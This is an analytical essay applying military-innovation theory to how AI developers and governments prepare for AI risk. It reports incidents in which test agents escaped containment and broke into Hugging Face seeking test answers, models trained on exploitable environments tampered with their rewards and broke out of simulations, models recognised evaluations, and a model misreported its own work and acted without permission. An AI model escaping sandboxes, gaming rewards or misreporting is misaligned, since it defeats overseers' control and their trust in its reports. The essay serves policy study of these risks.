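Between 1975 and 1989, only 43 of some 1,400 articles in the Army journal *Military Review*, about 3 per cent, dealt with low-intensity conflict, a category that includes guerrilla war. The number of articles is only a rough guide to what officers knew, and the Army had good reason to concentrate on the Soviet forces facing it in Europe. But it could also have kept a small group of specialists in guerrilla war, with decent careers and a school of their own. Army boards had not rewarded such work when Kennedy asked them to, and after the Vietnam War few ambitious officers had any reason to preserve what it had taught them.

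German officers had studied their defeat of 1918 much more systematically. The difference suggests that losing a war gives an army strong reasons to look for an explanation, but also to prefer one that lets it keep preparing for the kind of war it likes to fight.

### When fighting changes a force quickly

Hoffman is more hopeful than Rosen. In *Mars Adapting*, he argues that the militaries that learn best usually win wars, rather than those with the best technology or pre-war doctrine. Britain's adoption of convoys in 1917 is a good example of fast change that lasted. That April, German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. The Admiralty had resisted grouping merchant ships under naval escort, partly because it thought there were too many to protect. Its published figures showed about 2,500 arrivals in British ports each week, but they included every small coastal vessel. Reginald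 Henderson, the officer who later championed British carriers, helped establish that only about 120 to 140 of these were ocean-going ships.

A trial convoy left Gibraltar in May, and by the autumn convoys were protecting much of Britain's ocean trade. The British reintroduced them almost at once when war began again in 1939. The case contradicts any claim that wartime learning is always slow or temporary, but it supports Rosen's argument about measurement, because an important obstacle to convoys disappeared once someone counted the relevant ships. The US Navy did not apply the lesson in early 1942, when it let merchant ships sail along the American coast without convoys and German submarines sank hundreds of them.

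Lockwood's wartime experiments were less clearly successful. In April 1943 he saw an early sonar that could detect mines, and he pushed hard to get it tested and installed. In June 1945 nine submarines used it to pass through minefields into the Sea of Japan, where they sank 28 cargo ships. Hoffman presents this as a model of wartime learning, but the effort took twenty-six months, by which time few large targets remained, and one submarine was lost with its whole crew.

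The war in Ukraine provides more recent evidence that militaries adapt quickly in wartime. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target. When operators report that its range is too short or its warhead too weak, the manufacturer responds within weeks. Ukraine's government programme Brave1 moves commercial technology into combat equally fast, and software developers work close to the units that use their products. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment.

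That comparison is a little unfair, because improving a drone is much easier than developing a new aircraft. The claim that 77.7 per cent of Lancets hit their targets also comes from Russia, one of the combatants. Most of these upgrades are the kind of learning Rosen expected to go well in war, since the drone's job is clear and video can show whether it hit. It is harder to tell from video how much the strikes contribute to winning.

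Ukraine made a larger change when it decided, two years after the full-scale invasion, to make its unmanned forces a separate branch. That delay is close to those in Rosen's cases. Nobody can yet know how well the branch will preserve its methods in peacetime. Ruzic thinks other countries can copy particular practices, such as placing engineers with combat units, but not the whole system, because it depends on a threat to the nation's existence. The British defence minister Luke Pollard has called for cutting procurement times from six years to two. If Britain does this and keeps to it after the fighting in Ukraine ends, it will have learned a good deal from another country's crisis.

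### What a crisis can and cannot supply

Britain's war against communist guerrillas in Malaya, which began in 1948, shows both the value of a crisis and its limits. Sir Harold Briggs began to change the British strategy in 1950, before Sir Gerald Templer took over in 1952. Raveh gives Templer too much credit by saying that commanders used methods from the jungle war against Japan until he arrived and put more effort into winning the population's support. But Templer had authority over both the army and the civil government, granted a few months after the guerrillas killed his predecessor as high commissioner. Ministers would hardly have given one general that much power in quieter times.

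A crisis can therefore give leaders evidence of failure, a reason to act quickly and the power to replace people who obstruct change, but it does not show them whether they are replacing the right people. The US Navy could remove a submarine captain in an afternoon, but it took almost two years to establish what was wrong with his torpedoes. The time leaders have to find the problem also depends on the enemy. The British in Malaya could recover from a slow start because the guerrillas were too weak to win quickly, whereas France in 1940 was defeated in about six weeks.

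The British also had trouble keeping what they learned. In Malaya they learned that the police had to be fair if they wanted the population's help. In Cyprus, a few years later, they relied on a brutal and corrupt force that included many Turkish Cypriots, which antagonized the Greek majority. The army recorded its experience in manuals in 1963 and 1969, yet Raveh finds that its commanders again failed to apply it properly in Northern Ireland. Keeping a lesson takes years of teaching, practice and suitable appointments, and most of that work has to happen after the crisis, when the pressure to do it has gone.

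## What does Posen's account imply for institutions preparing for AI risks?

If Posen's theory holds for AI, developers and government agencies will mostly keep to their routines until outsiders with authority see a serious threat and find experts willing to work with them. This is an inference, because Posen wrote about armies and no well-known version of his theory covers AI companies. In the nearest scholarly work, which concerns military AI, the political scientist Andreas Kruck asks why even the United States has struggled to control military innovation when the experts driving it work for private companies. He draws on a theory that governments face a tradeoff between competence and control, in which the more a government relies on a company's expertise, the harder it becomes to tell the company what to do.

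### From armies to AI developers

Posen accepted that militaries adopt new weapons fairly readily but resist changes in how they organize and fight. A frontier AI developer can likewise release new models every few months while resisting changes to its routine of training a model, testing it and releasing it on a schedule that competitors help to set. A safeguard that delays a release has an obvious, immediate downside, and nobody can measure its benefit if the harm it is meant to prevent has never happened. Developers also share the other motive Posen described. They want to run their own affairs, and commercial secrecy helps them do so.

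The comparison is weaker for the people involved, because an AI researcher can resign and find another job more quickly than an infantry officer can, so mavericks should be easier to find. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, a leading AI developer, in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people close to the Senate's negotiations who said that his resignation was a large part of the reason for a bipartisan safety bill. But Coxon only partly fits Posen's description, because a maverick is supposed to give politicians a workable alternative as well as a warning, and a resignation mostly supplies the warning.

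Several kinds of outsider could fill the role of Posen's ministers. Legislatures can impose duties, and regulators can demand documents and penalize companies that break rules. Auditors may understand the models better than either, but they have only the authority that a law or contract gives them. Rival states have no authority over a foreign developer, but in Posen's theory, fear of them leads everyone else to act.

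### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test used agents, AI-based programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. OpenAI meant to keep them in a closed test environment. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, an agent reached the internet on 9 July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to the test environment. More than 700 agents then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

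Hardwareluxx says they were looking for the answers to their test. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August that they seemed more interested in how the scoring worked. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found no effect on its customers' other models and data.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

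Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had got into other organizations' systems. It seems to have done this without a regulator ordering it, which counts against a strict reading of Posen. But it began the review only after a competitor's failure had become public.

The break-in exposed a serious failure but caused little lasting damage, so it was closer to a near miss than a crisis. It is a useful case for Posen's theory because he thought outsiders could act on a visible threat before a disaster.

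### Laws and inquiries before and after the disclosure

Legislators had acted before the incident in July. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to have outside experts test the models, to monitor them once they are on the market and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, three days before the agents got out.

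These laws support Posen's claim that outsiders can respond to a danger without waiting for a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that outsiders can change how a developer works. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. At the time of the break-in, hardly anyone had tried to make a developer follow the rules.

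Much more happened after the disclosure, and it is tempting to credit the break-in with all of it.

| Action | Date | Under way before OpenAI's disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement of duties on general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | Yes; the 2024 law set the date |
| AI Kill Switch Act in the US House | Introduced 23 July, not passed | Unclear |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside assessment and auditing of AI | Passed later in 2026 | Yes; legislators introduced both in 2025 |
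| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Subpoenas in October | Apparently |
| Voluntary White House accord | 29 September | No public sign of it |
| EU questions about particular incidents | 6 November | No |

The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is the clearest example of how dates can mislead about what caused a response. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes demands for documents in October, almost three months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. But Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the inquiry had begun before that disclosure. The later incidents therefore cannot have started the inquiry, though they may have widened it or made it more urgent.

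Other events came between the break-in and the accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the end of September. Coxon resigned, and heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, after which AI shares fell around the world. An election was also approaching. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills. Domestic politics could therefore have led politicians to take up AI, much as it led French politicians to shorten military service.

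The contents of a measure are better evidence of what caused it than its date. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on incident reporting and independent audits, grew out of a draft published in June. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on keeping models contained because of the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in influenced what the bill might say but was not the reason the bill existed. The link to incidents is even clearer in November, when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

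### A visible threat and a divided government

By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on the most dangerous models. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to fast-track a bill requiring developers to install an emergency off switch. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that Congress should first understand the technology better. He offered a committee to study it, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Two weeks later, the main negotiations had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

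Posen's theory explains this outcome poorly, as it did France in the 1930s. American politicians faced a visible threat and had the authority to act and plenty of willing experts. Deborah Avant's work on divided governments explains it better. The president had said that existing powers were enough, so senators were negotiating over a bill he would probably not sign. Federal and state authorities were also working against each other. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* notes that in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. When authorities disagree, a developer can side with whichever one requires the least of it.

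In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version of the FRONTIER Act, which one of the Act's two original sponsors had not yet accepted, and plans for hearings on how AI companies disclose incidents. House members from both parties also started a caucus that intends to look into the causes of AI failures soon after they happen. But Trump can still veto bills, so the new Congress could be more alarmed than the old one without being any more able to pass a law.

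### When rivalry favours speed

In Posen's cases, a growing foreign threat made ministers examine whether their army was ready. American leaders also think about AI with a foreign rival in mind, but many mainly fear falling behind China, which gives them a reason to intervene in favour of faster development.

The Pentagon's civilian leaders already made this kind of intervention in January 2026, when they issued a strategy for adopting AI on the principle that "speed wins." They rank the danger of moving too slowly above the danger of AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend, as Sullivan (2026) notes in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*. Military exercises that make too little use of AI may lose resources. The strategy also calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down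 an Old System*. Yet in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half. The Pentagon also missed the deadlines for setting up three new bodies that Congress had authorized to test AI and oversee its use.

Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the staff cuts and missed deadlines do not depend on his opinions. The case looks much like the civilian intervention Posen described, in that civilians saw a rival, overrode a cautious bureaucracy and got it to move faster. Such intervention can evidently speed up work on AI and still make the preparations for an accident worse.

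Anthropic, an AI developer, has faced the same pressure. It would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and in February the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk. In June the president ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. Kane and Chaudhry see problems in letting companies decide such matters. But they also note that the Pentagon now has a reason to prefer suppliers that set fewer limits, and that it lacks the means to check what any of them provide.

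Rivalry can be compatible with caution. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are competing less over spending than over which country's organizations can adopt AI successfully. If he is right, careful testing could be an advantage, because soldiers tend to avoid systems they do not trust. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, has said that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without giving up America's lead.

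Both arguments are reasonable, but they work best for ordinary reliability. A commander wants a targeting system that identifies the right building, and may find out fairly soon if it doesn't. A safeguard against losing control of a much more capable model gives him no immediate advantage. Leaders would have to fear losing control about as much as they fear the rival for Posen's mechanism to produce such a safeguard.

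### What outsiders do not know

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that her officials had learned of some AI incidents from the press, even though the companies must report them. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her explanation that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This is worse than the problem Posen's ministers had, because a general who might hide his doubts about a doctrine from a minister still knew where his divisions were.

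Limited knowledge also leads to rules that don't cover the risks they were written for. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, described the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to the incident. The Act would let the government order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. But it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The break-in began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that drew attention to it.

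European lawyers are having a similar argument. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the law does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. That reading may prevail, but a company could contest it for a long time. The Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty when Hardwareluxx reported on its inquiry.

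A developer can also comply only on paper, as the US Army did when President Kennedy ordered it to take up counterinsurgency. The White House accord leaves room for something similar. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves." CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced in December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. A company could meet both dates without changing how it trains or tests a model. The value of these commitments depends on what the auditor may examine and what happens after a bad report.

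Developers may also propose their own rules to avoid harsher ones, as Posen later suggested militaries do. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of losses above $1 billion or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. None of the incidents disclosed so far had caused close to that much harm.

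Anthropic may have proposed the draft to head off a stricter law, to get some law passed in a divided Congress, or because it thinks these are the right limits. We can't tell which from the text. Whatever the motive, the draft would impose real duties, including tests, public reports and protection for whistleblowers.

### Audits, embedded evaluators and government testers

Outsiders who lack knowledge can try to hire people who have it, and most current proposals amount to this. Anthropic's draft would require regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the most serious kind would have 72 hours to report it. This would give auditors a duty to someone other than the company, which the accord does not clearly do. The Mark 14 torpedo is a good argument for such a rule, since the bureau that designed it also judged whether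 it worked. But an auditor who depends on a few developers for business has some of the bureau's reasons to be lenient, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work within a company and can see models before release. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Such evaluators might have noticed the trouble at OpenAI in July, because it began in an internal test of an unreleased model, which an audit of finished products would not have covered. But they are there by invitation, and an evaluator whom the company can send home lacks the protection that a politician gives the maverick in Posen's account. A law could provide that protection by guaranteeing access and forbidding retaliation.

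Government testers have more authority but are often short of people. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his bill, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a powerful model before its release. If the agency ran out of time, the company could release the model anyway. That clause stops officials from blocking a product by working slowly, but it also means that a thorough review depends on the agency having enough staff to finish in time.

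A review before release would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to preventing such incidents, because it would let the commerce secretary restrict the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would still need someone inside the company, or a very good reporting system, to learn of the risk in time.

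### What extra time would buy

Many people who worry about AI want to slow its development so that institutions can prepare. Posen's theory suggests that the value of the extra time depends largely on when it comes. British governments cut back their air defence programme whenever Europe seemed calmer, and an extra quiet year in the 1920s would probably have led to very few more fighters. A year gained before politicians are worried about AI might likewise produce little preparation. Extra time is more useful after they have seen a warning, when they want to act but have not yet worked out what to do.

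Institutions would need a lot of time to prepare. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, but the AI Office could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until two years later. A developer that releases a major model every four months would release six in that time. Kane and Chaudhry report that a security clearance alone takes most of a year, so an agency that decides today to hire testers may not have them at work until several models later. Slower AI development would let institutions finish more of this work while the rules and tests still fit the models in use. It would also give legislators time to notice when a bill does not cover the incident that prompted it.

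Governments can get some of the same benefit by noticing the danger earlier. Ministers in the 1930s could gauge the threat by counting foreign bombers. Mandatory incident reports could similarly help governments see the danger from AI, if companies knew enough about their own agents to file them. Reports of small failures would give politicians a reason to act before a large one, although people could also take them as a sign that the systems are safe, as they can with an airline's near misses.

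Extra time to prepare is harder to obtain when only one country slows down. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones did not, leaders in Washington might see the delay itself as the threat and use their authority to end it.

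## What does Rosen's account imply for institutions preparing for AI risks?

If Rosen's theory holds for AI, an institution will prepare for a harm nobody has seen only if respected people inside it work out how that harm would happen, turn their answer into everyday work, and promote those who do it well to positions of authority. This is an inference, because Rosen wrote about armed services. A navy cannot hire an admiral from a competitor, whereas a frontier AI developer can recruit a head of safety from another company. Still, an observer applying Rosen's theory would study what employees do all day and who gets promoted, rather than the laws and regulators that Posen's theory would lead them to study.

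### An account of a harm nobody has seen

In Rosen's account, a theory of victory had to be specific enough to plan with. For AI, the equivalent would be a step-by-step account of how a harm would arise and where someone could stop it. The claim that advanced AI might escape human control is too vague to plan with, as was the belief that aircraft would be useful at sea.

Anthropic began writing down such accounts in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its announcement of the third version, Anthropic (2026) says that language models in 2023 were little more than chat interfaces, and that it wrote the policy for risks "not present at the time." The policy required stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar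 frameworks within months.

The accounts were much better for near dangers than for distant ones. Anthropic had a fairly clear idea of how a person with modest resources might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. It developed classifiers, which are programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and it put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025. It deliberately left most of the safeguards for models several generations away undefined, hoping to define them later. In Rosen's terms, it had a theory for the first danger but only intended to develop one for the rest.

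A more recent account describes how a model might learn to behave dangerously during training. Models learn partly by attempting tasks in practice environments and earning rewards for success. A model that can earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, may learn to cheat elsewhere too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this, in which researchers trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. The model then tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated computer systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

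This comes close to what Rosen meant, because employees can learn from it what to look for and what to repair, but it is incomplete. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, and Anthropic was testing its own hypothesis. Models from its better-checked training had still gained access to three organizations' real systems, and the company does not think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

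A government testing institute cannot retrain a model, so it needs a different account. That account has to end with something a government can do, such as restricting the model or warning the companies that run power grids. Finding that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack helps much less if no official has worked out how to respond.

### A pledge and the people who can change it

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless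 of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to report on risks every three to six months and to publish safety goals. The company will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as binding.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, the federal government had shown little interest in safety, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For the last, it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against model theft "currently not possible." These difficulties are real, but we would expect the same reasons from a company that did not want to stop while its competitors continued, so we can't tell from its explanation which consideration mattered most.

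Rosen's theory makes the change unsurprising. A written rule depends on whoever has the power to rewrite it, which is why he put more weight on promotions than on orders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision may reflect learning, and a policy for unfamiliar risks probably should change, but it also means that the protection depends mostly on the judgement of the people who revise the policy. Rosen would ask whether those people had built their careers on the work the policy requires.

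The pledge also failed in part because a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead. Rosen's theory does not cover this problem, and promoting more safety researchers would not solve it. The US Navy, by contrast, could adopt carriers without waiting for Japan to agree.

### Work that people can be good at

Developers now have plenty of daily work that could serve as Rosen's critical tasks. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi's commentary on the company's first safety framework, describes OpenAI's plan for a dedicated team to test the limits of its models and write reports on the results. The framework also included "safety drills" to see how the company would cope with an emergency, as *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes, and these drills are close to military exercises.

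Checking training environments is a less glamorous example. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. By the spring, its engineers were producing environments faster than its reviewers could check them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and had their owners test and repair them. Reviewers found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. These checks are easy to count, as Joseph Reeves's launches from the *Langley* were. But a reviewer who finds a fault delays somebody else's training run, so managers may not welcome the finding. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

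OpenAI went further in September 2026 and proposed that developers write safety cases before continuing the most advanced training. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Other industries with dangerous technology have long required them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star," because nobody yet knows how to make a safety case for AI that is as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

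The guidelines would also affect careers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The executives in charge of the run would answer for the safety case, which would count in their performance reviews. This last idea is very close to Rosen's, since it would make safety part of how the people who build powerful models are judged, instead of leaving it to specialists whom they can ignore. Its effect would depend on how much the safety case counted in a review compared with finishing on time.

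Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist among those who would have to approve a run. He would add the board and some of the technical staff, so that the power to object is not confined to one level of management. He doubts that even the full list of measures would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to the public.

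Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees warned top executives earlier in 2026, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule. The reporters saw the messages, though the employees spoke anonymously. If the account is right, OpenAI already had people who understood the danger but nobody with enough authority to act on it. Its safety cases came after the break-in, so they are weak evidence that a developer can make such changes without an incident of that kind.

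Anthropic's security effort is better evidence, because it began in early April, months before either company disclosed an incident. After its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to working on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Leaders can evidently redirect a young company quickly without a disaster. But the effort largely missed evaluations run by other organizations, where the July incidents occurred. The engineers' moves were also temporary. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort repaired many weaknesses but did not create a new kind of career.

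### Model evaluations and war games

Model evaluations are the closest thing developers have to war games. A tester gives the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and observes what it can and will do. Testers can repeat an evaluation far more often than the Naval War College could replay a game, and they run some cyber evaluations many thousands of times. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically plan to test a model during training, before release and afterwards.

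Another advantage of an evaluation over a war game is that testers use the real AI model. In the games at Newport, umpires used tables to decide how well a ship could shoot. Testers can see directly whether a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, so they should learn more about what it can do than officers could learn about a fleet by moving miniature ships across a floor.

Unlike a model ship in a war game, an AI model may be able to recognise a test, and if it does, it may behave better there than elsewhere. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that if one transcript of each kind were picked at random, it would give the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the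 time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The researchers asked the models directly, so the experiment does not show how often models notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour when they do.

If a model behaves well but knows it is being tested, the tester learns little about how it would behave otherwise. By September 2026, OpenAI considered this problem serious enough to include in its training guidelines. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company proposed that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits that would block a run.

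The opposite mistake can also be dangerous, although it wasn't at Newport, where a student who misunderstood the game could not have sunk a real ship. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, testers had told its model Claude that it had no internet access, when it did. When Claude came across evidence that the systems it was attacking were real, it may have explained the evidence away. In one case the imaginary target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it cannot.

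Evaluations also miss some failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model that could work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from these failures before restoring limited access. This resembles the exchange between the War College and the fleet. It suggests that developers should use a new model cautiously themselves before they trust their test results. However, some of the learning came from small failures instead of foresight.

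Even a large number of tests may not settle how much biological risk an AI model poses. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous too. By the time such studies finish, the company has more powerful models, whereas the Navy had the same carriers from one year's exercise to the next.

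Even so, developers do sometimes act on a bad result. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and too ready to act without permission. Unlike the organizers of Millennium Challenge, OpenAI's leaders accepted a result they presumably did not want. But this was two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when politicians were watching closely, so it is hard to know whether they would have done the same before the break-in.

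Evaluations also give a government testing institute experience that it would otherwise have to get from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, access to the live internet in its own tests, and found that the model took unauthorised actions there. An institute learns a good deal about containing a model by running such tests, although they can themselves cause harm.

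### Who reaches positions of authority

Rosen would judge a developer by whether people who made their names in safety later helped to run it. A good test would compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who worked on safety with those of people who trained models, among everyone who joined the developer in the same year. A few individual careers cannot replace such data, but they show that a path from safety work to leadership is possible and that it can disappear quickly.

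Dario Amodei is the most favourable example. He co-wrote a well-known 2016 paper on AI safety problems, later led research at OpenAI, and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which he runs. Jasmine Wang interned on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019, led a team at the UK institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025, where she helped lead its work on safety cases. People who developed early accounts of AI catastrophe outside the companies have also joined them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith looks back on his research into how AI systems might seek power as he leaves a grant-making foundation for a developer.

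Developers also recruit people from other kinds of AI work. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the company seeks engineers at several levels of seniority and requires no experience in safety. This is a little like the short course that turned established naval officers into aviation observers. A respected engineer who moves into safety brings a reputation that a newcomer lacks. Headcount alone is a much weaker sign of influence. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the company hired 32 specialists, but if they are junior, they may have less influence than one person who can stop a release.

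Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was the kind of sponsor Rosen described, and had helped build the company's most successful models. In July 2023 OpenAI put him and Jan Leike in charge of a new team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. The team had its sponsor for less than a year, while William Moffett protected naval aviators for almost twelve years.

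The company later dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) dates the dismissals to two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which included a promise to work with outside auditors. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers explain that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Both jobs required a lot of contact with outsiders, and the three do not believe they went beyond what their work allowed.

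OpenAI disagrees. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found more than their letter described. They denied that the company dismisses anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders do not have the evidence to decide who is right. For Rosen's theory, what other employees conclude about their own prospects may matter more. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but fear would be a natural reaction among people who do similar work and are unsure where the limits are.

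A company can also separate safety from its main business too thoroughly, the danger Moffett saw in a separate corps for aviators. An employee who spends ten years in a safety team may become head of safety but never a plausible choice to run the company or its research. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) shows that the leading developers had senior councils or boards to review the most serious risks. These bodies are useful, but at least one member needs to know the work well enough to challenge the people who want to proceed. Moving promising researchers between model training and safety, as naval aviators moved between flying and ordinary duty aboard ship, would probably produce more people who can do this than enlarging the safety department would.

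Almost everyone at a government testing institute works on testing, so testers there should face less competition from other specialities. But the institute's director may still be a minor official in the wider government. Wang's career suggests another problem, which is that a developer may gain the authority and experience of someone the government helped to train, though one case cannot show how common this is. Rosen's theory suggests giving testers a route into the senior posts that control technology and security policy, where they could act on test results as well as report them.

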